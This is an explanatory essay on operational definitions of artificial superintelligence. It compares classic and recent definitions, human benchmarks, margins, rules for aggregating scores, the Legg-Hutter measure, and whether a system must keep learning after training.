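# Operational definitions of artificial superintelligence: what it must solve, and whether it must keep learning

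## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an artificial system that far exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains. One step below it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. The idea of a superintelligent machine dates to the 1960s, but for most of the time since then nobody needed a precise definition, because no machine was close to being superintelligent. Machines are now better than people at much intellectual work and worse at some of the rest. Legislators have proposed banning superintelligence, and in November 2026 people were disputing whether it had already arrived. People can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they define the word differently.

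An operational definition removes that kind of disagreement by stating the observation or measurement that decides whether a term applies. If "feverish" is defined as having an oral temperature above 38 degrees Celsius, two nurses with working thermometers will nearly always agree on who is feverish. "Smarter than humans" has no such definition yet. A pocket calculator is smarter than humans if the task is long division, and a program that drafts a competent legal brief is smarter than most humans at that task but perhaps not smarter than a good barrister. Before anyone can run a test, somebody has to decide which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, how far it must surpass them, how to combine many results into one verdict, and what kind of thing counts as a candidate.

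*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that when researchers leave a concept vague, they make claims that no experiment could refute and design tests that may not measure what they think they measure. Using the same word also gives the false impression that they all have the same goal. The paper is mainly about AGI, but it lists "superintelligence" among the terms with similar problems. Making a definition measurable doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing, and the paper warns that turning a contested concept into a benchmark tends to produce one more leaderboard to compete on.

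*From AGI to ASI*, a long report from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats intelligence as a continuum, on which an exact threshold matters less than a large and recognizable gap between AGI and ASI. This loose definition is reasonable for discussing the routes from one to the other, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to decide about a particular system.

### The classic wordings

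The oldest definition still in use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates this more formally, calling a machine superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain.

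Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument depends only on superiority in machine design, so he had no need to explain how anyone would check the others.

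In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom softened the "all" by describing an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative science, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields a single brain does much better. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

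The version most people now quote is from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). This version compares it with "humans", where the earlier wording had the best human brains. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, which uses "the best current human minds", and adds that Bostrom admits it is vague. Government texts have the same gaps. *Superintelligence*, Vallotton's (2025) assessment for the Swiss defence department, defines ASI as intelligence that exceeds human cognitive abilities "in all domains".

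| Definition | Tasks | Humans | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "all the intellectual activities" | "any man however clever" | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "practically every field" | "the best human brains" | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom, 2014, in Erler and Müller | "virtually all domains of interest" | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all domains of human activity | tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working for ten years | reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less |

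### Tasks, people, margins

The word "cognitive" slightly narrows the set of tasks a superintelligence must be able to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains in a note that cognitive tasks exclude those that require direct physical interaction, such as feats of dexterity, but include telling a person or another AI how to do them. A superintelligence therefore wouldn't need to be able to juggle, but it would need to be excellent at teaching juggling.

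A superintelligence has a breadth that a chess program lacks. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, but neither program can draft a letter. Erler and Müller follow Bostrom in calling such programs "domain-specific" superintelligences, while *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the term "savant", which also covers pocket calculators. Genewein and colleagues exclude such systems from ASI however far they surpass humans, and a chess program is also too narrow to be an AGI. An AGI has the required breadth with roughly human skill, and an ASI must also surpass humans.

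Even "superhuman at chess" is ambiguous. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but cannot use them. Black can keep moving the king forever, and a human can easily see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any person, evaluates the position as winning for White. Whether Stockfish surpasses humans at chess therefore depends on whether we count games won or positions judged correctly.

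A definition also has to specify which humans the system is compared with, and proposals range from the median adult to whole organizations. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the median adult and the bar for ASI above the best that a large, well-run group of experts could achieve. Bostrom had excluded scientific communities from his definition of superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues use such a group as the benchmark. They also limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Better tools make people more capable, and without some such limit the humans could in principle build an ASI and use it to win the comparison.

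Attempts at a precise definition have been least precise about the margin by which ASI must exceed human performance. In *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2024) write A(T) for a system's performance on task T and H(T) for human performance. Narrow AI then has A(T) ≤ H(T) on its one task, AGI has A(T) = H(T) on every task, and ASI has A(T) ≫ H(T) on every task. The formula for narrow AI can't be right, because their own examples include chess and Go programs that beat every human player. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) corrected it less than three months later in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*. With U as a score for the quality of a solution, narrow AI now has U[A(x)] ≥ U[H(x)] on one task x and falls short on the others, AGI has U[A(x)] ≥ U[H(x)] for every x, and ASI has U[A(x)] ≫ U[H(x)] for every x. AGI and ASI now differ only in the use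 of "≥" or "≫", and they don't specify how large a margin "≫" requires.

A second problem with requiring a large lead on every task is that some tasks leave no room for one. Two competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can far surpass a competent human at the game, and on a literal reading of "every task" no machine could be superintelligent. Arbital, a reference wiki with many entries on AI alignment, sensibly requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain.

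A definition must also settle how to combine the results. Under Good's "all", a single failure disqualifies a system. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few failures but doesn't say how many, so it is unclear whether the imaginary superintelligence diagrammed in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, which is ahead of humans in 17 of 20 domains, would qualify. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. With an average, a huge lead in one place can offset a failure in another, which neither Good nor Bostrom allowed for.

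### From trained model to agent

A definition of superintelligence has to settle what sort of thing can qualify. Bostrom's definitions leave open how a superintelligence is built. With present-day AI, the question is harder than it looks because the model a company trains is not quite the same as the system people use.

Today's leading systems are built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer gives the network a stretch of text with the continuation hidden, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This is repeated an enormous number of times. In a further stage of training, people or automatic checks score whole answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring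 answers more likely. Once training stops, the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. A model in this state is called a frozen model.

A frozen model can still respond to new information, because each output depends on both the weights and the context, which is the text and other input the model can read while producing that output. If a user types in the rules of a card game invented that morning, the model can play it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Kim and colleagues note in their survey that it involves no additional training. The model loses the context when the conversation ends, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

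External memory and tools let a system change its behavior in response to experience while its model's weights stay fixed. Suppose a programmer runs a frozen model in a loop to repair faulty software. The model reads an error report and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the context, which the model reads before writing the next command. This system is an agent because it receives observations and chooses actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. Suppose the agent also writes a note to a file, which serves as external memory, recording that the tests fail unless a certain server is running. A week later, a new session begins by reading the file and starts the server first.

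Some designs combine frozen and trainable parts. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Intelligence Growth*, paired a frozen language model, which acts as a checker, with a small diffusion model (a type of network best known for generating images) that remains trainable. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a tester also has to decide whether a lesson that one copy has learned counts as something the whole system knows.

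### Two conditions

Most of these decisions concern performance, and together they set a capability condition that the system must solve cognitively demanding tasks, whether or not humans have solved them. Kim and colleagues' example of such a task in 2025 was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then open and was solved by an AI-assisted proof in November 2026. An open problem has no human score to compare with, so somebody has to check the answer itself.

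An updating condition would restrict what kind of system qualifies as superintelligent. It requires an agent whose state changes lastingly through its own interaction with the world, where "state" means everything inside the agent that its past has changed and that affects what it does next. Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence by how well it performs and did not include this condition.

Most of the literature treats the two conditions separately. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) comes close to joining them. It defines ASI by capability alone, as performing a wide range of tasks at "a level which no human can match". It then claims that any such system must be open-ended, which means roughly that it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Because this is a claim about superintelligence and not part of the definition,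 it could turn out to be false. Yuan and Chua (2026) make the same kind of claim in *Situation Perception* when they argue that the path to ASI depends on an ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds, and that this ability requires long-term memory and active learning.

Definitions of AGI mention learning more often than definitions of ASI do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can "learn and perform" almost any intellectual task a human can, and the description of full AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes efficient learning. If every ASI is also an AGI in this sense, then some requirement to learn applies to ASI too. But it is unclear what has to do the learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that "generality" can mean the capacity to be trained for any task or the ability to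 perform many tasks fixed in advance, and a frozen model might well perform many tasks without being trainable for new ones. Genewein and colleagues face this question with AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no computer could fully run. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they hold that it should be compared with a network design plus its training method, scored over a lifetime, rather than with a trained model.

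The updating condition is more or less demanding depending on what counts as a change of state. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls an agent self-evolving if its own experience changes its parameters (its weights), context, tools or architecture. By that standard, the software-repairing agent with its file of notes already updates itself, but if only changes to the weights count, it never has.

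## Tasks humans can solve: which people, and by what margin

If people can already do a task, we can find out whether a machine does it better by having both do it and comparing the results. It is harder to agree on the terms of the comparison, starting with which tasks count as cognitive.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives writing software, formulating scientific theories and running a company as examples of cognitive tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use "cognitive" to mean non-physical in *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI". They also require a general system to handle metacognitive tasks (managing its own thinking), such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.

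*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer division. It lists eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. "Generation" means producing outputs, including text, speech and the movements of a body or a robot. The paper shares three authors with the one by Morris and colleagues, and both come from Google DeepMind, but they treat physical skill differently. Morris and colleagues say that it makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI, while Burnell and colleagues include motor control in a faculty that they expect an AGI to have.

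Many tasks are both cognitive and physical. A surgeon, for example, decides where to cut partly from how the tissue feels. Morris and colleagues discuss a set of tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. They allow that a system may need experience in a physical body to gain the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks depend on, but they don't make a body part of the definition of AGI. By contrast, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about general AI that, in a copy on Longterm Wiki, requires general robotic capabilities as well as success in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine.

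Requiring physical skill makes sense in a forecast of when machines could do all human work, but less sense in a definition of superintelligence, because a system that surpassed every living scientist, lawyer and programmer would not qualify if it couldn't cook. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a more practical boundary: it counts the jobs that people can do from home through a computer. Some jobs are still hard to classify, such as that of a surgeon who operates a robot from another building, but a labor statistician could sort most jobs this way without a theory of cognition.

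### From the median adult to the best expert

The lowest human standard in common use is the median adult, which Genewein and colleagues adopt for AGI. They equate it with the level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI", but Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English writing, for example, against people who are literate and fluent in English. The difference is large for specialized work. The median adult can't program at all, so a system that writes ten working lines of code beats the median adult but may still be worse than nearly every programmer.

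Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, reasoning that real-world tasks often require knowledge from formal education. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult" and bases its framework on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition. Both standards are for AGI. A system could outperform such adults at everything and still be much worse at physics than a good physicist.

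For superintelligence, the usual standard is the best individual. Morris and colleagues place it at the top of a scale with six levels:

| Level | Human standard | Narrow example | A general system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI |
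| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | smart speakers such as Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

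A general system reaches a level by meeting the standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They listed every higher level of general system as not yet achieved, but that assessment is three years old. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to be AGI.

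In September 2025, Morris and colleagues revised their paper and renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Other researchers have proposed larger changes. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it is too crude to class every system as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, replace the single level with a separate percentile for each faculty. Genewein and colleagues keep a top level but compare the system with large groups of experts.

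"Outperforms 100% of humans" is clearer than "far surpasses", but it sets no margin. A system only slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify, whereas Good and Bostrom both required a large lead. Level 4 is also much further below Level 5 than the percentages suggest. In a field with a million skilled people, 10,000 are in the top 1%, and most of those are far worse than the best person in the field.

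The meaning of "outperforms" is also unclear. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, yet Morris and colleagues place both programs at Level 4. They call their placements approximate, but these two are defensible. Kasparov won one of his six games and Lee won one of his five, so neither program had shown that it would win every time.

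Nobody can test all humans, and a sample is a poor guide to the best of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample, but pointed out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. As more people take part, the median of a sample stabilizes while the maximum keeps rising. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A system that beats everyone in a sample of 1,000 may therefore be well short of the best person alive. In chess, testers can avoid this problem by inviting the world champion, but some skills, such as marriage counseling, have no world ranking.

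Sources give different names to a system that matches the best expert in every field without surpassing any of them. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that no single human has this range of expertise, and that only a large group of top experts would have it collectively. It classes such a system as AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for anything more capable. The AI Futures Project calls the same system a top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, and also places ASI above it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they use the terms.

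### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups as well as individual experts because an AI system need not resemble an individual. If one system runs as millions of copies, it is unclear whether to compare it with a person or a crowd, so they require ASI to beat both. The crowd is a group of experts recruited from the entire human population, and it can use either its best member or a team of the ideal size. For example, if one poet would write a better poem alone than with a committee, the system has to beat the poet.

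The group consists of tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. They spend ten years on a single problem, and an ASI must reliably do better in about a tenth of the time or less.

If "tens of thousands" of experts means 20,000, ten years of their work is 200,000 person-years, and the system has to produce something better in about one year. A system made of copies that each worked at the pace of one expert would need 200,000 copies to match that effort, even if they divided the work perfectly. But the phrase could also mean 90,000 experts, or 900,000 person-years, so the wording leaves more than a fourfold range. Dividing the work perfectly is also unrealistic, because when the result of one experiment determines the next, the two can't run at the same time, and extra copies don't help.

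The size of the group matters much more for some tasks than for others. One good translator can translate a letter in an hour, and adding 19,999 colleagues and ten years would hardly improve the translation. A system can be much faster than the translator, but not much better. Genewein and colleagues list the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks among AI's recent achievements. A team of people could have done this too, so the achievement is impressive for its speed. A large group might find a treatment for a disease where any one member would fail, and a system would then have to find a better treatment than theirs.

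Genewein and colleagues offer an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. A pocket calculator already meets this standard for multiplication, because a mathematician's help doesn't improve its answers.

Let S(A) be the score of the system alone, S(H) the score of the humans alone and S(A+H) the score of the two together. The obsolescence test requires S(A) to be almost equal to S(A+H). As long as the humans can tell when the system's help is bad, they can ignore it, so S(A+H) is at least as high as S(H). A system that passes must therefore at least roughly match the humans. But even a system that beats 20,000 experts by a wide margin overall might improve when they correct its work in a few areas where they know better. It would then pass the test against the experts and fail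 the obsolescence test. Genewein and colleagues think the obsolescence test could be much harder to pass than the test against experts, because people working with a powerful AI might still add something long after it had overtaken them.

They prefer the comparison with groups of experts, partly because "obsolescence" invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, getting outputs from it that people find worthwhile would still require people. However, the obsolescence test is easier to carry out. Testers could give the same problems to the system alone and to the system with a team of living experts, using whatever tools exist that year. The main danger is that the experts might be bad at using the system. If the interface were confusing enough, they would add nothing, and a mediocre system would look like a superintelligence.

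### Why the human standard moves

An accountant can do more with a spreadsheet than with a paper ledger, and Genewein and colleagues point out that textbooks and education have a similar effect. A definition that compares machines with humans therefore sets a standard that changes as people's tools and education change. Genewein and colleagues fix the standard by giving the experts only the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010, which also prevents the experts from building an ASI of their own. In 2010, people had fast computers, search engines and the internet, but nothing like today's language models.

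The limit is less clear than it seems, because the experts have ten years to invent things. In the decade after 2010, a team far smaller than 20,000 built AlphaGo, although they had better chips than were on sale in 2010. Genewein and colleagues say that their imaginary group couldn't build an ASI in that time, which seems right. But the group could still build a strong Go program, and the human standard at Go would then be that program's play rather than a person's.

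The fixed date also gives the machine an advantage that grows every year. The experts have only the textbooks and papers of 2010, while the system's developers can train it on everything published since, a head start of sixteen years in 2026. More and more of the system's lead could then come from science that humans did after 2010 rather than from its own intelligence. It would be fairer to let the experts read current research while still denying them modern AI.

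Burnell and colleagues instead give the people and the machine the same tools. If the machine can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches, and the people should at least be able to search too. They acknowledge that when whole systems are tested with their tools, the same model seems more intelligent if it has better software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

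Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared with a machine should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car with modern driver-assistance features, because that is the realistic alternative. Similarly, an employer deciding whether to give a job to a machine needs to compare it with a current employee using current software. The 2010 standard is more useful for measuring how far machines exceed what people could do without them. A system could far surpass the experts of 2010 and still be only slightly better than a present-day employee with a good AI assistant.

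### Definitions that could settle a forecast

Anyone who predicts when ASI will arrive needs a definition that can show whether the prediction came true. The AI Futures Project gives one for TED-AI and a more demanding one for ASI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, still forecasts when both will arrive. Its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed AI down wouldn't prove them wrong.

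To qualify as a TED-AI, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing capacity. A limit on computing is a good idea because a system could otherwise qualify by spending huge sums on every task.

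Testing for TED-AI would be expensive but possible, because a random sample of jobs would be enough. If the system could do fewer than 95% of remote jobs, its chance of passing 60 randomly chosen jobs in a row would be less than 0.95^60, or about 5%. Sixty passes without a failure would therefore be good evidence that it could do at least 95%, but somebody would have to judge each one. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an employee of a research group that tracks AI progress chose real tasks from their own work, had AI agents attempt them, and judged the results subjectively. Doing this for sixty occupations would take many such people, and they would disagree about how much checking and correction "fully automate" allows.

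The test is also easier to meet than the description of TED-AI. A TED-AI is supposed to be at least as good as the top human experts, but to automate most jobs, a system only has to do them about as well as the people who have them now. The top experts' jobs might well be among the 5% that a system can fail at and still pass the test.

The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI is one of the few that specify a margin. The system's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, again in 95% of remote jobs. In chess, for example, the best human player has a rating of about 2,850. If the median professional is at 2,500, the best player's lead is 350 points, and a superintelligent player needs 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. If the median professional is at 2,000, it needs 4,550. The result depends heavily on who counts as a professional. To apply the same standard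 to every occupation, the AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the job, and uses the median of that group. This is a reasonable way to make occupations comparable, but nobody can observe such a group.

Few jobs have anything like a chess rating, so the definition measures skill in standard deviations. The AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless people from the process that produced the actual ones, as if from parallel Earths. A person's or system's percentile in that population corresponds to a position on a bell curve, which we can call s. The condition for ASI is then:

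s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

The median is at zero, so s(ASI) = 3 × s(best human). If the best human is one in a million, s(best human) is about 4.75 and the ASI must score about 14.3. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would score that high. We couldn't learn what such a performance looks like from any sample of humans, so a tester would be relying on the assumed shape of the curve, not measurement. The formula replaces "far surpass" with a number, but in most jobs nobody could check whether a system had reached it.

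In the Metaculus question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), people forecast the time from a weak form of AGI to the first "superintelligent oracle". An oracle usually means a system that answers questions and doesn't act on its own. In one version of the page, 239 forecasters gave an estimate of 21.2 months. In another, the estimate is 22.4 months, with a range from 5 to 159 months. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in 2300.

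The count of months to an oracle starts only when weak AGI arrives, so weak AGI needs a definition too. Metaculus defines AGI with a short list of specific tasks. For weak AGI, all of them are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, and they include scoring at least 90% on a set of language puzzles. For the stronger question, which requires robotics, the tasks need only be ones that some humans can do. A system can pass the conversation test with a single good demonstration, and the site's administrators decide whether the test was well designed. This approach takes much less work than testing sixty occupations and will probably produce a definite answer. But a system could pass every item on a short list without being generally capable, and forecasters who haven't read the full criteria may be predicting a different event.

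| Definition | What a test would need | Where judges would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | the best person in each field | who is best, and whether one win is enough |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert groups | about 200,000 person-years for each problem | what the imaginary group would achieve |
| Genewein and colleagues, obsolescence | trials with and without a large group of people | how small a human contribution counts as none |
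| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | about 60 random jobs, with no failures | whether the work is good enough |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | the same jobs, with a scale that extends far beyond humans | how to measure the lead |
| Metaculus, general AI | a demonstration of each feat | whether each test was well designed |

The comparison with expert groups would be by far the most expensive. At $100,000 per expert per year, 200,000 person-years of work on one problem would cost $20 billion. The comparison also requires experts whose knowledge stops at 2010, and nobody could recruit them. Judges would have to estimate what the group would have achieved, and people who disagree about whether a system is superintelligent will probably disagree about that estimate too.

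Showing that a system falls short takes much less work than showing that it qualifies. Morris and colleagues note that to rule out a given level of AGI, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A similar approach works for the DeepMind standard, even though its group of experts is imaginary. If one living expert, using only the tools of 2010, reliably beats the system at a task, the group would beat it too, because the group could have recruited that expert.

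## Combining many results into one verdict

Good's definition rules out a system if people beat it at even one task. Later definitions require only "virtually all" domains or "most" tasks, so a tester needs a rule for turning a long list of results into a yes or a no. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning, partly because nobody has agreed on how to combine abilities. There is no agreed way to combine them for superintelligence either.

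### One list of scores, several verdicts

Suppose testers measure a system in five domains, on a scale where 1.0 means as good as the best human expert. It scores 5.0 in mathematics, 2.0 in programming, 1.2 in law, 0.6 in running a year-long project and 0.4 in learning an unfamiliar job. Suppose also that a combined score above 1.0 makes a system superintelligent.

| Rule | Result | Superintelligent? |
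|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 5.0 | yes |
| Mean | 1.84 | yes |
| Geometric mean | 1.24 | yes |
| Share of domains above 1.0 | 60% | yes for "most", no for "virtually all" |
| Harmonic mean | 0.88 | no |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | no |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. The harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Low scores pull both down more than they pull down the ordinary mean, and they pull the harmonic mean down the most.

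The ordinary mean is high mainly because of mathematics, where the system scores more than in the other four domains combined. If the system were only as good as the best mathematician in that domain, its mean would drop to 1.04. The ordinary mean also gives contradictory verdicts depending on whose performance is set at 1.0. If we set the system's performance at 1.0 instead, the experts get 0.2, 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 2.5, for a mean of 1.14, which ranks them above the system. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because the experts get 0.81 when the system gets 1.24.

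A score of 5.0 could also mean different things. A system might solve five times as many problems as the best mathematician, or the same problems in a fifth of the time. The share of domains above 1.0 avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on who does better in each domain. But it ignores the size of the lead, so a system that scored 1.01 in three domains and zero in the other two would also get 60%.

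The testers also have to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. If they split mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory, and the system scores 5.0 in each, its mean rises from 1.84 to 2.74 and its share from 60% to 71%, even though the system hasn't changed.

Splitting mathematics doesn't help the system under the lowest-score rule, but that rule is hard to apply to a long list. Suppose a system is better than the experts in all of 100 domains, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it to be worse. Its chance of passing every test is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Testers would have to repeat any test the system failed, or even a system this good would almost never qualify.

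*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms made up of people, AI or both, has a similarly strict rule. It represents each type of person as a point whose coordinates are competence and ability to coordinate. The convex hull of these points, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would make, contains every average that a firm of humans could achieve. An AI inside the hull is a "minimal AGI", and an AI that dominates the whole hull is superintelligent. When this scheme is applied to the five domains above, the invented system fits neither category. The system's mathematical ability puts it outside the hull, but it can't dominate people who are better at running projects.

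### A weighted average over every possible task

The most ambitious combining rule covers every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

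- π is the agent, which chooses an action after each observation.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, so an environment is also a task.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
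- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their example tasks, two coins are tossed and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing how many land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They illustrate it with a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. We consider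 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If one environment took 20 bits to describe and another took 30, the first would count 2^10 = 1,024 times as much. Complexity here is different from difficulty. A complex environment would be very easy if it gave the agent full reward whatever it did.

The formula favors breadth. Deep Blue collects a high reward at chess and little elsewhere, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic program that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this program takes the action that has worked best so far, and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's.

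Nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate K. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. No general method can tell which programs will eventually stop and which will run forever, so we can keep finding shorter descriptions but can't know in general that we have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

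Even a perfect calculation would have limited value for deciding whether a system is superintelligent, because the weights have little to do with what people care about. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. Flawless chess would then add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. A year of running a company takes a much longer description and would count for even less. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

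*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a serious objection because Occam's razor is the reason for using these weights rather than others. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, but then somebody has to choose and weight those tasks. The "virtually all" in their definition of ASI is closer to a share of tasks than to an average score.

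### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and uses a short list of tests that anyone can carry out. It divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each and adds up the points. A total of 100% means that a system matches a well-educated adult. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models:

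| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage means taking in new information and keeping it. The tests include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and summarizing the end of a novel a user showed it the day before. Both models scored zero.

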